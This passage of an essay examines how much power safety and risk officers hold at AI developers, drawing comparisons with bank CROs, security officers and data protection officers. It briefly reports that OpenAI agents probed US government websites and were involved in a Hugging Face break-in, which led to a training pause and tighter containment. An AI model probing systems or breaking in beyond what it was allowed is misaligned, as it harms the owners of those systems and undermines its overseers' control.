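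Public pressure may have mattered just as much. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to "hit pause" again. The pause ended on 1 October. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a later OpenAI post, describes how the company strengthened its containment and used its strongest models to test it.

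On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind. OpenAI was still developing a framework to put this into practice. If it makes the documents a binding requirement, whoever can reject them will have much the same power over training that Anthropic's RSO has over releases.

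### Restrictions at Anthropic

Anthropic took a similar approach with Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work. It released a safer version in June 2026. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

In August, however, Anthropic argued that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's as long as the measures in its 186-page risk report held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If Anthropic followed its own procedure, the chief executive and the RSO had both approved that report, so the RSO's approval had in effect become part of the company's public case for not pausing.

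By late November, Anthropic had decided to delay training its next model. The RSO may have asked for the delay, agreed to it, or only heard about it.

### Who made the decisions

OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September explain the pauses and the Astra delay in some detail, but do not name who made the decisions. Neither post mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC. The group may have recommended the delay over the leadership's objections, or Sam Altman may have wanted it without being asked. Altman was willing to discuss the danger in public. According to Axios, he told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

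No officer at a frontier developer appears to have publicly overruled a chief executive on a release. This is limited evidence that officers lack the power to do so, because such disputes may stay private. An officer who won would have good reason to let the chief executive announce the delay as a joint decision, since they would still have to work together. The chief executive would also prefer that investors not know who gave way. An officer who lost might resign without explaining why.

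When NASA launched a shuttle in 2006, the public knew who had objected, who had overruled them and why. An AI company could make its own record clearer in the same way, by publishing what its safety group recommended before each major release and whether the leadership agreed. It would not have to reveal how the model worked.

Anthropic gives its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust each Risk Report and the internal criticism of it, and shows the full report to at least 200 employees. Some of those employees might contradict a chief executive who misrepresented the view of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). But Anthropic's policy does not require the report to record disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO, so employees might see only the pair's final decision.

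### How a veto affects who gets the job

Giving risk executives a veto would let a good one stop more of the dangerous releases, but it could also change who gets the job. A chief executive can reject a strict adviser's advice, but a strict officer with a veto could hold up every launch. The chief executive would therefore have more reason to choose someone pliable.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one would cause $10 billion of harm. Any delay costs $50 million but gives the company time to prevent the harm. A strict officer objects to 70% of dangerous releases and 10% of safe ones.

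With a veto, the strict officer stops a dangerous release in 1.4% of cases (70% of the 2% that are dangerous), which prevents an average of $140 million of harm per release. The officer also delays a safe release in 9.8% of cases (10% of the 98% that are safe). Delays happen in 11.2% of cases and cost an average of $5.6 million across all releases, which leaves a net benefit of about $134 million per release. If the officer could only advise, and the chief executive followed half of the objections at random, the net benefit would be half as large, about $67 million.

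Suppose the veto leads the chief executive to appoint a pliable officer, who objects to only 30% of dangerous releases and 4% of safe ones. This officer prevents an average of $60 million of harm and causes about $2.3 million of delays, for a net benefit of about $58 million. The company would have done better with the strict officer as an adviser without a veto.

| Officer | Average harm prevented | Average cost of delays | Net benefit per release |
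|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, with a veto | $140 million | $5.6 million | $134 million |
| Strict, heeded half the time | $70 million | $2.8 million | $67 million |
| Pliable, with a veto | $60 million | $2.3 million | $58 million |
| Pliable, heeded half the time | $30 million | $1.1 million | $29 million |

The best reply is that chief executives choose pliable advisers too, because a strict adviser can still write an embarrassing memo, alarm the directors or tell colleagues that the model is unsafe. In this example, giving a pliable adviser a veto doubles the benefit from $29 million to $58 million. Even if a veto always led to a pliable officer, it would be worth having as long as the adviser would otherwise have been pliable at least about a quarter of the time. The case for a veto is stronger if some chief executives appoint strict officers despite it.

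The result also depends on how well the chief executive listens. If the chief executive chose at random which of a strict adviser's objections to follow, and followed fewer than about 43% of them, even a pliable officer with a veto would do more good. But a sensible chief executive would follow correct objections more often than mistaken ones. Accepting 80% of the correct objections and 20% of the mistaken ones would raise the strict adviser's benefit to about $110 million, much closer to that of a strict officer with a veto.

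A delay could easily cost a leading developer more than $50 million. If it cost $500 million, the strict officer with a veto would be worth $84 million per release, the strict adviser $42 million and the pliable officer with a veto about $37 million. The order is the same as with a $50 million delay, but the differences are smaller. If a delay cost $50 million and the harm at stake were below about $400 million, the strict officer's veto would cost more than it saved.

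These totals count harm to everyone, whereas a chief executive may count only the company's losses. On average, a strict officer with a veto prevents $80 million more harm than a pliable one and causes $3.3 million more in delay costs. If the company would bear less than about 4% of the harm, it saves money by appointing the pliable officer. The same is true of advisers, but the company saves only half as much, so the chief executive has less reason to care who gets the job.

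Anthropic's choice of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) doesn't fit either type neatly. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* records that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the company's chief technology officer. Neither was likely to approve a release out of fear of losing the job. But co-founders may share a view of which risks are worth taking, and an officer who sincerely agrees with the chief executive will object no more often than one who is afraid to disagree.

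A company could reduce the veto's influence on the choice of officer by letting someone other than the chief executive make the appointment. Directors would be better if they cared about harm to the public, but directors who thought only of shareholders would have the same financial reason to prefer a pliable officer. Trustees with no stake in the company would not have that reason, but they would know less about the candidates and might well ask the chief executive to recommend one.

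## Turnover, dismissal and personal liability

A chief executive may be able to replace a strict risk executive. Suppose the risk executive vetoes a release and asks for six more weeks. Recruiting a respected successor would probably take longer than that, but the chief executive could name an acting officer the same afternoon. The chief executive could therefore get around the veto by replacing the person who holds it, unless the board has to approve both the dismissal and the acting officer.

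If every release needs the AI risk officer's signature, a vacancy blocks all releases, and the company will hurry to fill the post. The company can take its time if the officer only has the power to object, because releases can go ahead while the post is empty.

Turnover weakens a risk executive even when nobody is threatening to fire them. A newcomer has to learn which tests are reliable, which researchers admit their doubts and what the company has promised in the past. If a developer releases a major model roughly every 110 days, an executive who stays for eight months will see about two releases. Long service is also a problem, because people are reluctant to question safeguards they approved themselves. In 2025 OpenAI began rotating the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group every year, and told the newsletter Obsolete that this would balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives".

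### Reasons for leaving

A company that dismisses an executive for objecting shows that the executive's authority was weak and warns the successor against objecting. Dismissing an executive after a failure has caused harm may make the next one more careful, but it is unfair to someone who warned of the danger and had no power to prevent it.

An executive who resigns in protest gains public attention but loses any remaining influence inside the company. Threatening to resign can be more effective than resigning, because the executive can no longer use the threat after leaving. In a reorganisation, the company moves the executive's work elsewhere or abolishes the post. It may have good reasons for doing so, but it can also use a reorganisation to remove a critic without having to find fault with them.

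Companies rarely admit to dismissing someone for objecting. They usually cite poor working relationships, a broken rule or a reorganization, and sometimes that is the true reason. Even official inquiries into failed banks, which had access to private records and could question the people involved, found it hard to determine the true reason for a dismissal.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk during 2004 at HBOS, a British bank that failed in October 2008. In November 2004 the bank told him he was redundant. He complained to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator at the time, that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well and that its retail division resisted being challenged. HBOS later settled his claim for more than half a million pounds.

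HBOS asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, although KPMG was the bank's auditor and Moore was a former KPMG partner. KPMG met 28 people, and James Crosby, the bank's chief executive, complained that it interviewed "far too many people for far too long". KPMG concluded that Moore's poor relationships with colleagues were a key reason for his departure, and said it had seen no evidence that he lost his job for doing it "too well". In *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), Britain's two current financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA, called the choice of KPMG inappropriate even by the standards of the time but thought its review comprehensive.

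KPMG's explanation and Moore's could both be true. A risk officer who objects often will get on badly with the people whose plans he opposes, and KPMG relied partly on what directors and senior executives thought of Moore.

Even if Moore was right about his dismissal, the dismissal probably did not cause the bank's failure. His complaint was about the retail division, and he told the FSA that he had good relations with all the others. The losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made the bank insolvent whatever happened to its funding, according to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013). Moore later described a wider problem to the commission, testifying that people who checked on others at the bank faced threatening behaviour and that senior executives ignored his warnings,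 according to City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*.

The appointments that followed did the clearest damage. In January 2005 HBOS made Jo Dawson, who had a background in sales, its first group risk director. She moved to a more senior job after about a year, and her successor left after 18 months. The FCA and PRA counted three directors in three years, none of them a risk specialist, and concluded that this weakened the risk office's influence. By the end of 2005 the bank had also lost its three most senior and qualified risk staff.

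A risk director who hopes to run a lending division next year has a reason not to annoy the people who run it now, so nobody had to fire these directors to keep them cautious. Crosby told the FSA that Dawson could use the post as a "launch pad for a more senior role". The parliamentary commission, in a passage reproduced in Bright Law's *Case study*, thought successive risk directors were "fatally weakened", partly because they knew their career prospects lay elsewhere in the bank. Dawson also told the commission that her office had no right to veto anything.

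### Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman Brothers

Madelyn Antoncic was chief risk officer of the investment bank Lehman Brothers until the third quarter of 2007, a year before it collapsed. Financial Training Partners says that Lehman replaced her after she resisted an increase in the bank's appetite for risk, and that her successor, the chief financial officer, had no risk management experience. The account is second-hand and gets the successor's first name wrong, so it is weak evidence of Lehman's motive.

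Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, found that Lehman Brothers "repeatedly exceeded its own internal risk limits and controls", as CNNMoney (2010) reported, and blamed a wide range of bad decisions by management. He testified to the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that in late 2006 managers chose to disregard the limit on the size of single transactions because they were losing profitable deals because of it. Lehman then agreed to dozens of deals far above the limit. It also raised its overall risk limit to make room for one large purchase, the apartment company Archstone.

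Managers stopped enforcing the transaction limit while Antoncic was still CRO, so keeping her might not have saved the bank. Valukas did not present her removal as the cause of the collapse. He also concluded that the executives' risk decisions, however bad, fell within the discretion the law gives them.

### Eight months without a CRO at Silicon Valley Bank

Laura Izurieta stepped down as CRO of Silicon Valley Bank in April 2022, and her permanent successor, Kim Olson, took over around the start of 2023, shortly before the bank failed in March. Between April and December 2022, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from below 0.5% to above 4%, which sharply reduced the value of the bank's bonds. The bank had no CRO for most of the time when one should have been pressing it to limit the damage.

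In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement". It blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to control the risks from rising interest rates and from depositors who might all withdraw their money at once. It also blamed its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The vacancy was one sign of poor governance, but the Federal Reserve did not treat it as the cause. The bank had bought most of the bonds by the end of 2021, when it still had a CRO. The directors were not simply absent either, since the board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before.

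In all three cases the risk officer's departure may have been a symptom of the bank's determination to grow quickly. Such a bank is more likely to lose a strict officer, leave the post empty or fill it with someone inexperienced, and it would probably have taken large risks anyway.

### How long security officers stay

There are far more chief information security officers (CISOs) than there have been CROs at failed banks, but the published figures on their tenure seem to contradict one another. Hildreth, reporting the IANS and Artico Search survey, gives an average of nine years, while other figures range from 18 to 26 months.

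The nine-year figure appears to cover a person's whole career as a CISO, since, according to the same passage, most had held the post at several organisations. The 26-month figure measures time in one job and comes from a survey published in 2020 by Nominet, the company that runs Britain's internet domain names. The 18-month figure also usually refers to one job, but people often repeat it without explaining how it was calculated. The career and single-job figures are compatible, since a CISO who had held four posts for 26 months each would have almost nine years of experience.

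The relevant measure for authority is how long an executive stays in one job. A survey of current executives can make tenure look shorter than it is, because it counts only the time each has served so far. If every CISO stayed exactly four years, a survey would typically show an average of two years in the job.

Hildreth also reports that nearly seven in ten CISOs were open to changing jobs within a year, though not necessarily planning to. Some wanted a larger company or a broader executive role. Attractive outside offers can even make it easier for an officer to refuse something, because dismissal would harm them less.

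Some companies dismiss security leaders after a breach. Equifax announced the departures of its chief information officer (CIO) and its head of security about a week after it disclosed its 2017 breach. In a 2019 study, Rajiv Banker and Cecilia Feng found that a breach caused by a deficiency in a company's systems made its CIO 72% more likely to leave. Breaches caused by criminal fraud or human error had no such effect. This suggests that companies distinguish between failures their executives could have prevented and those they could not. But the study covers CIOs, and it counts departures for any reason.

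### The prosecution of Joe Sullivan

A security officer can be held personally liable as well as dismissed. In 2016 two hackers stole the data of 57 million customers and drivers from the taxi company Uber. Joe Sullivan, its chief security officer, arranged for Uber to pay them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had recently testified to the agency.

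A new chief executive fired Sullivan in 2017. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The case alarmed many security officers, but the jury convicted Sullivan of hiding the breach from the government, not of failing to stop the hackers. An officer who reported a breach honestly would have little to fear from this precedent, although one whose chief executive wanted to keep quiet would be in a difficult position. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive in 2016, who had known about the payment.

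### The case against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software and used it to enter the networks of customers, including government agencies. The SEC accused SolarWinds and Brown of misleading investors about how good the company's security was. The SEC had never before brought such a case against a CISO.

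In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about what the company said after the attack, but let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was fraudulent. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. Brown faced no penalty, but he spent two years defending himself.

The SEC's evidence included internal presentations in which Brown had warned that the state of the company's security left its critical assets "very vulnerable", while the company's website described strong protections. Other officers could learn from this either to correct such public statements or to stop writing frank presentations.

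### Whether liability helps the officer

Personal liability can help an officer refuse to approve something false. If an AI risk executive has to sign a public report on a model's safety, they can tell the chief executive that they won't risk prosecution by leaving out a failed test. The chief executive can't easily call this excessive caution, because a replacement would face the same risk. But this liability protects only the accuracy of the report, so the company can disclose the failed test and still release the model.

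Making the officer liable for any harm after a release would cover more cases, but it could produce too many objections. An officer who might go to prison if a model caused a disaster but would lose nothing from a delay would have reason to object to almost every release, and the chief executive would learn to ignore the objections, including the correct ones.

Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) found that 78% of 650 CISOs were concerned about being held liable for security incidents. The survey took place in July and August 2025 (Oxford Economics, *The CISO Report 2026*, 2026), before the SEC dropped its case against Brown. Concern is only weak evidence that good candidates are turning the job down, because many might accept the risk in return for higher pay, insurance or a promise that the company will cover their legal costs.

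The best-supported worry is that officers will write records defensively, as Michael Power predicted risk managers in general would. Brown's case gave officers a specific reason to soften their warnings, and Sullivan's gave them a reason to involve lawyers before writing anything down. Both reactions would leave directors with a less candid record.

Liability could do more good if it fell on the people who take the risks. At HBOS, the regulator fined Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending, £500,000 and banned him from senior banking posts. It did not fine any of the three risk directors. Littleton Chambers, a group of barristers, notes that Cummings was the only board executive censured in this way. If the head of product at an AI company could be fined for a reckless release, they might welcome a risk executive's objection instead of trying to get around it. But this would work only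 if the penalty were likely, and the regulator did not fine Cummings until four years after the bank failed.

### OpenAI's safety teams and leaders since 2023

Turnover has so far been the main threat to the authority of AI risk executives, none of whom has been prosecuted over a release. OpenAI has the longest public record of such turnover, partly because it named and publicised its safety teams. A company that never announces a safety team can close it without the public noticing.

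| Team or post at OpenAI | Leader | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 |
| Head of safety systems | Saachi Jain, at first as interim | From July 2026 |
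| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 |
| Head of Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 |
| Head of Preparedness | No head announced | About March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 |

The three teams did different work, so their closures do not all mean the same thing. Superalignment was meant to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power but never delivered that amount, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete. OpenAI closed the team after both leaders left. Leike wrote at the time that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, 2026).

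OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Brundage, whose departure Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that no frontier developer was ready and said he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the Mission Alignment team was responsible for promoting the company's stated mission and had only seven employees when OpenAI moved them to other teams. Closing it probably made little difference to whether anyone could stop a release.

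The head of Preparedness at OpenAI led the assessment of catastrophic risks, so turnover in that post matters most here. Three people held it for a combined total of about 22 of the 33 months between the team's creation and July 2026. None stayed as long as the 26 months that Nominet found for CISOs. OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning, and Candela chose to become an intern on a healthcare team. Obsolete reported that the company had announced neither change, and quoted an unnamed former senior employee who thought Mądry had at one point been the only safety leader there with any power.

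After Candela left the role, OpenAI spread the work across several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance, including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. In July 2025, with no head of Preparedness, the company treated its new product, ChatGPT agent, as highly capable in biology and added safeguards before releasing it. So a committee can apply a written threshold while that job is vacant, though it is less clear that a committee would fight for a delay the threshold did not require.

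In July 2026 Heidecke left, and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web also reports that critics think a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Jain's part of the company now answers to someone who is also responsible for research, but it is not clear from this who sets Jain's pay.

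### The dispute over Preparedness

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's duties among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied the report and said the Preparedness team had leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI's ability to improve itself.

Journalists responded to the denial in different ways. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for repeating the story and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW added the denial but did not retract its article. It noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputed that senior staff in different teams were handling different risks.

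Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change by saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. This is a common argument for spreading safety work among the people who develop models, but it is somewhat inconsistent with the claim that only one person's job had changed.

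OpenAI and the *Financial Times* may mean different things by a "team". If the same people still do the same work but no longer have a common head, OpenAI can fairly say that the team exists, even though the *Financial Times* can fairly say that something has gone. Both accounts agree that Scandinaro moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves, and neither names a successor. No executive below Jain now seems to have the whole range of catastrophic risks as their main job, so she would have to combine the warnings from each area herself, on top of her other duties. OpenAI did slow its Astra model within days of the change, so the new arrangement did not prevent caution.

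### Dismissals and a protest at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

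Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety above the company's short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

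Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to protect its secrets, and the researchers may have broken a rule. The company may also have enforced that rule more strictly against people who were causing it trouble. It would help to know whether other OpenAI employees had shared similar material for commercial reasons and kept their jobs.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Both had worked on safety, according to *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024). Aschenbrenner later said he had angered the company by sending the board a memo about its weak security. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect"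 on colleagues who wanted to publish research about AI's risks.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's culture was broken. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

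Robinson's criticism is credible because he knew how the company prepared its reports and gave up a well-paid job to speak out. However, he criticized a whole culture and did not describe a particular release that he had tried and failed to stop. His successor, who lacks his experience, will write the thirteenth report.

### The record at other developers

Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) less often. Sam McCandlish held the post from 2023 until Jared Kaplan took over about a year later, and nobody has reported a dispute behind the change. Anthropic has also hired people who left OpenAI, including Leike. But in February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned publicly. He wrote in an open letter about how hard he had found it, there and elsewhere, to let values govern actions. Like Robinson, he did not name a decision he had tried to reverse.

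Turnover among senior safety leaders has been lower at Google DeepMind, as far as outsiders can tell. One of those leaders, Shane Legg, co-founded the company. In early 2024 DeepMind also set up a new safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan. Google's worst disputes of this kind were in an older ethics team outside DeepMind. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led that team with Margaret Mitchell, left after a disagreement over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru, so outsiders could not easily tell whether that was the real reason, as with OpenAI's researchers in 2026.

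Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to teams that build generative AI or the infrastructure for it. The company said the staff would continue to work on preventing harm. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2026. Meta had no head of catastrophic risk, so there was no departure from that post to record.

CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's already small safety team, including the head of product safety, had left in the preceding weeks. Regulators in several countries were then investigating the company's chatbot, Grok, for producing sexualised images of real people. The departures left xAI with fewer safety staff who could object to the image feature, though they do not show that anyone had objected or that Elon Musk, who runs the company, had overruled them.

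## What law and outside oversight add to the role

A company can overrule its AI risk executive, replace them or abolish their job, and it can usually rewrite any policy that gave them power. It has no such control over laws, regulators or courts, so some people think the executive has only the authority that comes from outside the company.

### Why outside backing matters

If the six-week delay would cost $50 million, a chief executive who cares only about profit will overrule the risk executive unless releasing the model now would cost more. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a frontier developer's worldwide annual turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. If releasing the model now would break the Act, even a one-in-twenty chance of the maximum fine would cost $60 million on average, so waiting would be cheaper. Any successor could point to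 the same fine, so the risk executive doesn't have to be well liked or hard to replace.

Evidence from inside companies supports this view. AI ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues found that legal arguments moved product teams more than any others. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company had ignored them. In emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing. The staff apparently could not make the executives act on their concerns.

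Lawsuits can help a risk executive even where no law mentions the role. OpenAI now faces a class action over the break-in, and in the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An executive who asks for more testing can tell the chief executive how a court might later judge a refusal.

Risk executives can also have authority without outside pressure. No law required Anthropic to delay training its next model in November 2026. A chief executive who already fears an accident may listen to a risk executive who has no statutory protection.

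### The danger of minimal compliance

A law can far more easily make a company appoint a risk officer than make its chief executive listen to that officer. Researchers could not detect that American banks became safer after the Dodd-Frank Act required them to appoint chief risk officers. Edelman's work on civil rights law suggests that judges may also accept the existence of such a post as a sign of good faith.

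Data protection officers are a larger test. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one at public bodies, and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities questioned organisations and their officers about the role and received more than 17,000 replies. Most of the officers said they had clearly defined duties and nobody told them how to carry them out. But the European Data Protection Board, which published the results in January 2024, found organisations that had not appointed a required officer, officers with too little time or money, and officers who did not report to top management. Organisations were describing their own compliance to their regulators, so actual compliance may be worse.

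This is a good argument against laws that require only a title. Some laws also protect the officer's job, independence or access to the board, and a company would find it harder to satisfy those with a post that has no authority.

### Risk officers in banks

The US Federal Reserve's rule for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets requires a chief risk officer (CRO) who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The CRO must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective view of the company's risks. The rule protects the CRO's access to directors but provides no veto and no protection from dismissal. Silicon Valley Bank went about eight months without a CRO despite the rule.

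EU bank law also protects the head of risk's job. A bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who supervise its management, and the head of risk can go straight to those directors. A chief executive subject to this rule could not immediately dismiss a risk officer over a disagreement. However, the directors may agree with the chief executive and approve the dismissal.

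European law doesn't require a veto either. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines, a bank may let its head of risk veto decisions made below its top management body, as long as the bank specifies what the veto covers and how to appeal it. Such a veto is close to the fourth of the five grades of authority, a veto that a superior can overrule. Nobody seems to have measured whether the rule on removal has kept strict officers in their jobs.

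### Data protection officers

Under the GDPR, an organisation may not instruct its data protection officer how to do the job, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer must report directly to the highest level of management, but can only advise. But if an organisation's own assessment shows that a project would remain highly risky even with safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator normally has eight weeks to respond, can take six more if the project is complex, and can ban the project. A similar rule for AI would make it much easier for a risk executive to get a six-week delay, because the delay would no longer depend on persuading the chief executive.

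The ban on dismissal is weak because an employer can give some other reason. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, who also led its legal team, saying it was reorganising and outsourcing the work. German law goes further than the GDPR and allows dismissal only for a serious reason, whether or not it concerns data protection. It also protects the officer's employment for a year after they leave the role. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that member states may have stricter rules, provided the rules don't protect an officer who is unqualified or does the job badly.

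A second case shows when an employer may remove an officer. The chip maker X-FAB removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an officer has a conflict of interest if their other work involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided that chairing a works council was generally incompatible with the role, so X-FAB could remove him. Belgium's data protection authority had taken a similarly strict view in 2020, when it fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also led compliance, risk management and internal audit.

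If a similar test applied to AI, a person who decided how a company trained its models could hardly also be the officer who checked them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would probably fail the test because the same person is also the company's chief science officer.

### Security officers at New York's financial firms

New York's financial regulator requires the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to have a CISO, who reports in writing to the board at least once a year. Since 2024 the CISO and the highest-ranking executive have both had to sign an annual statement to the regulator. They must state either that the firm materially complied with the cybersecurity rules or where it fell short.

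A CISO can therefore refuse to sign a false statement, and the chief executive can't quietly send one without the CISO. The CISO also has a small power over exceptions. A firm needs the CISO's written approval to use an alternative to multi-factor authentication, which requires users to give a second proof of identity. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board similarly wanted to take the power to grant waivers away from NASA's programme managers.

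The regulation does not protect the CISO from dismissal, and it lets a firm fill the role through an outside company. A contractor who hopes to renew the contract may be even less willing than an employee to refuse to sign.

### Senior managers in British finance

Britain instead made the people who take risks answerable for them. Its Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, followed a recommendation from the parliamentary commission that examined HBOS. Regulators must approve each senior manager, including the chief executive, the CRO and the heads of major businesses, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

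This helps a CRO without adding to their formal powers. If the head of lending ignored a written warning and the bank then broke a rule, the warning would be evidence that the head of lending had failed to take a reasonable step. At an AI company with a similar regime, the head of product would have a personal reason to read the risk executive's memo about the failed tests.

Regulators have used the regime against few people. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's botched move to a new computer system. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have reason to tell a regulator that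 its rules work.

Requiring regulators' approval also makes it harder to replace a CRO with someone unsuitable. But the rules have allowed firms to cover a temporary or unforeseen absence without approval for up to 12 weeks, twice as long as the delay in the example.

### Clinical safety officers in England

The closest existing match to a risk officer who belongs to a profession is the clinical safety officer required by the safety standards of England's health service. Companies that make health software must each appoint one, as must the hospitals and other NHS organisations that use it. The officer must be an experienced clinician who knows how to manage risk and is registered with a professional body, such as the General Medical Council for doctors. The officer oversees the search for hazards and approves the safety case.

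A doctor who approved a safety case they knew to be misleading could lose the right to practise medicine as well as the job, and any replacement would face the same risk. But the employer can still look for a clinician who worries less, and the standards do not protect the officer from dismissal.

Enforcement is the weak point. Youssof Oskrochi and colleagues sent information requests to NHS organisations across England and reported in 2025 that most of the digital tools in use there had not been through the full safety process. The person in a safety post can't protect patients from software that nobody submits for review, however well the post is designed.

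| Rule | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US bank rule | The CRO's access to the board's risk committee | Protection from dismissal |
| EU bank law | The head of risk's job, unless supervising directors approve removal | A compulsory veto |
| GDPR | Freedom from instructions, and from dismissal for doing the job | A say in the final decision |
| New York's CISO rule | Reports to the board and a joint signature | Protection from dismissal |
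| UK Senior Managers Regime | The link between a decision and the person answerable for it | A veto |
| England's clinical safety standards | Professional qualifications and approval of the safety case | Protection from dismissal |

### The EU's code for AI developers

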